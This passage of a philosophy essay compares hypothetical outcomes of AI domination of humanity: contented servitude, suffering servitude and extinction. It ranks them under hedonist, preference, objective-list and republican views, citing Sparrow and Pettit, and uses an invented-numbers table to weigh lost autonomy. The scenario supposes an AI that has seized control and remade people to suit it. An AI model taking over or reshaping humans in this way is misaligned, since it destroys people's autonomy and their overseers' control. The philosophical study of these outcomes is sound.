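Someone who counts only suffering would rank the first two outcomes equally, because neither contains any. On a less strict view, which also gives happiness some weight, contented servitude would be the better of the two.

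On the preference theory, contented servitude ranks first because the contented mechanics have nearly everything they want. The order of the other two outcomes depends on whether the suffering captives would rather live or die. The ranking can change if past preferences also count. An altered adult once wanted to leave and to keep her own mind, and contented servitude frustrates both wishes. If she cared enough about keeping her mind, contented servitude could rank below suffering servitude for her. That change doesn't apply to a designed worker, who never had such a wish.

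Objective-list theories hold that several things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Typical lists include pleasure, friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy. Contented captives have pleasure and friends, and some of the knowledge and achievement that come from skilled work, but little autonomy. Suffering captives keep more of their own aims but can rarely act on them, and severe suffering spoils most of the other goods. On these theories, contented captives are usually better off than suffering ones, but this isn't guaranteed because the theories don't specify how much each good counts.

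The republican ranking is the most surprising. Nobody is free in any of the three outcomes, so republicans can compare them only by the chance that somebody will become free. Suffering captives have the best chance because they still want to escape. Contented captives might recover if the AI failed, but extinct people cannot. Someone who wanted only to minimise domination would put extinction first, since nobody would be left to dominate, but that makes freedom seem like a reason for there to be no people. Few republicans care about freedom alone, and Sparrow allows that in some circumstances we might have to accept that we should become an AI's pets. He asks only that we see the prospect as a "threat rather than promise".

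His concession is consistent, because an outcome can be a harm and still be better than the alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers on an objective list, that contented feelings are worth 4, severe suffering −8, and having a mind of one's own 3. For simplicity, assume that the other goods are the same in every life.

| Life | Feelings | Own mind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and content | 4 | 3 | 7 |
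| Contented servitude | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Never existing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suffering servitude | −8 | 3 | −5 |

The contented captive is 3 points worse off than a free person who feels exactly the same, so she has been harmed in a way that doesn't depend on her feelings. She is also 9 points better off than the suffering captive. Suffering with her own mind intact would be better for her than contentment only if having a mind of her own were worth more than 12 points, and better than no life at all only if it were worth more than 8. People who say they would rather suffer are in effect either valuing it at more than 12 points or doubting that the suffering would be so severe.

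In the example, the captive's lost autonomy counts as a missing good, like a friendship she never had. Someone might think that being remade to suit a captor is bad in itself and should get a negative value. If that value were below −4, the contented life would be worse than never existing, and extinction would be the better outcome. Sparrow and Pettit's arguments make it plausible that such a life lacks something important, but they don't show whether the lack is bad enough to make the life not worth living.
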